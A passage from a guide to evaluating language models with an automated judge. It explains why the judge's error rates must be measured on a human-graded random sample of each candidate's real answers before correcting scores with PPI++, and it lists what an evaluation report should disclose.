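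When a few candidates matter most, it is safer to grade a random sample of answers from each and use PPI++. A team that can't do this for every candidate can use the same judge error rates across candidates, but it should check those rates on a smaller sample from each new candidate and avoid drawing conclusions about small differences in score.

### Why control samples can't supply the error rates

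The formula needs the judge's error rates on the candidate's real answers. Error rates from control samples are not a substitute, even though a team can write those samples once and reuse them.

In the earlier example with 300 controls, the judge's pooled sensitivity was 93.3% and its pooled specificity was 91.7%, but its specificity on a realistic mix of wrong answers was only about 85%. If a candidate's true accuracy is 60% and the judge's sensitivity is the same for real answers, the judge will give it a score of 62%. Correcting that score with the pooled rates gives 63.1%, which is further from the true accuracy than the uncorrected score. Using the 85% specificity instead gives 60%.

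A team could weight each type of control by how often that type of answer occurs. But to learn how often, people would have to read a random sample of real answers, and they might as well grade those answers and use the grades for the correction. Even with the right weights, the invented answers of each type may be easier or harder to grade than the real ones.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, likewise tells evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The network is a group of nine countries and the European Union.

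The people who grade the sample also need to check the answer key. If they follow a key with errors, the corrected score will estimate what careful graders would have reported using that key, so it will still include the key's errors.

### What to report

Readers can only judge a corrected score if they know how the team obtained it. A report should state:

- the judge's exact model version and settings, and whether it saw the key
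- the full grading prompt, including the matching rule
- where the key came from, and who checked it
- how many answers people graded, how the team chose them, and which candidate wrote them
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals
- the raw score, the corrected score, the method of correction and the interval.

A report comparing candidates should give the judge's error rates separately for each one. If the candidates answered the same questions, the interval for the difference in their scores should be calculated from the question-by-question differences, because some questions are harder for both. The International Network also asks evaluators to use the same graders and scoring criteria for all models, and to record each change to the procedure and its effect on the results.

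With invented numbers, the results might read: "The judge accepted 75.5% of 1,000 answers. Two people graded another 200 of the same candidate's answers, chosen at random. The judge accepted 145 of the 150 correct answers (sensitivity 96.7%, 95% interval 92% to 99%) and rejected 47 of the 50 wrong ones (specificity 94%, 84% to 98%). After correction with PPI++, the accuracy is 76.1% (72.7% to 79.5%)."
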